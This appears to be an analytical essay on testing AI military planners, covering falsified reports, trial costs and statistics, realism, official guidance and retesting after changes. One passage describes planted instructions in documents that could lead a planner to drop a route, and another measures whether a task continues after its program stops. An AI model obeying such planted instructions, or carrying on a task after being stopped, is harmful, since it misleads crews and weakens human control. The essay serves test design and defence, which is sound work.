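Eurasia Review suggests that testers in a military exercise could deliberately remove an exercise label, insert contradictory reports, replay an old briefing, or send a simulated order towards a protected operational system. They would measure what the system blocked, what reached a person, how quickly people regained control, and whether any task continued after the program that started it had stopped. The last measurement also matters for fallback plans, because switching plans helps little if another program is still carrying out the old one.

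### Cost, realism and official guidance

Trials with people take a lot of time, and testing with falsified reports takes even more if those reports are as rare as they would be in service. Suppose testers want 60 runs in which people working with the planner receive falsified information, and each run takes 19 minutes, as planning by hand did in DASH-3. They need 1,200 runs (380 hours) if one run in 20 contains falsified information, but only 240 runs (76 hours) if one in four does.

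People who meet a false report in every fourth run will be more suspicious than they would be at work, so their rate of correct rejection will probably be too high. A reasonable compromise is to run most of the trial at this rate and then test a few new crews at a realistic one. If the results are very different, the runs with more false reports aren't a reliable guide to how crews would perform in ordinary service.

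Sixty runs also give only imprecise estimates. If people never wrongly accept a recommendation in 60 runs, the $3/N$ upper bound on the rate of wrong acceptance is 5%. If they correctly reject 42 of 60, or 70%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points each way. Both figures assume independent runs, and 60 runs by three crews provide much less information than one run by each of 60 crews.

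A test can be unrealistic even without false information. DASH-3 used unclassified approximations of the crews' usual networks and data, because certifying new software for the classified ones might take months. This let six companies take part but made the task less familiar to the crews, so the 48% viability rating is a doubtful baseline for experienced staff using their normal equipment. Crews might also miss a false value in an unfamiliar spreadsheet that they would notice in their own.

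In response to the objection that extra controls make exercises slow and artificial, Eurasia Review says organizers can make the fictional enemy as challenging as they like while limiting what the exercise's outputs can authorize outside it. This addresses the danger of fictional information affecting real operations, but crews who have been deceived repeatedly in training may still distrust a sound planner afterwards. Testers can check for this by measuring needless rejections again some weeks later, in runs with only true information.

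Official guidance is less specific than the test described here. According to Eurasia Review, NATO's revised AI strategy emphasizes traceability, reliability, governability and interoperable testing, but does not prescribe an acceptance test for the handover from exercises to operations. Traceability would help a crew see that two reports came from one source, and governability concerns whether people can stop a plan and switch to another. But a developer could record the source of every fact and give operators a working stop button without measuring whether they press it when the facts are false.

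Eurasia Review cites work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology documenting how instructions an AI agent encounters can redirect its use of tools. A test of a planner that reads documents should therefore include planted instructions as well as false facts. The planner might ignore a false report about a bridge but follow an instruction in the same message to remove the highway from its list of routes.

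### Testing again after a change

The results of a trial apply to one version of the planner, one display, one set of data sources and crews with a certain level of training. In DASH-2, an adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Another small adjustment could presumably lower it. Developers also changed the DASH-1 tools during the sprint in response to the crews' comments, which is a good way to improve software but makes it harder to tell which version the results apply to.

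Modular systems will make such changes more frequent. Researchers can swap components in COA-GPT without rebuilding it, and the Air Force's linking software lets competing programs exchange data. If each of three functions has three interchangeable programs, there are 27 combinations, and a crew's experience with one may not carry over to another. For example, one program might mark a fact as unconfirmed, and its replacement might omit the mark.

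Testers need not repeat the whole trial each time:

| What changed | People alone | Planner alone | People with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software or model | keep results | repeat | repeat |
| Display | keep results | keep results | repeat |
| Data source | repeat if people use it | repeat | repeat |
| Crews or their training | repeat | keep results | repeat |

Runs with the planner alone take little effort, so testers can repeat all of them for each new version. If the new version passes and gives the same recommendations and explanations as the old one, a few runs with people may be enough. If it recommends different plans, or presents them more persuasively, the old rates at which people correctly rejected plans no longer apply.

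War on the Rocks warns that officers who stop practising planning by hand may be unable to do it when a connection drops or their information becomes unreliable. Crews should therefore repeat the runs without the planner from time to time, even if the software hasn't changed. If their success rate with falsified information has fallen from 60% to 40% since the planner entered service, handing the decision back to them is a weaker fallback than it was.
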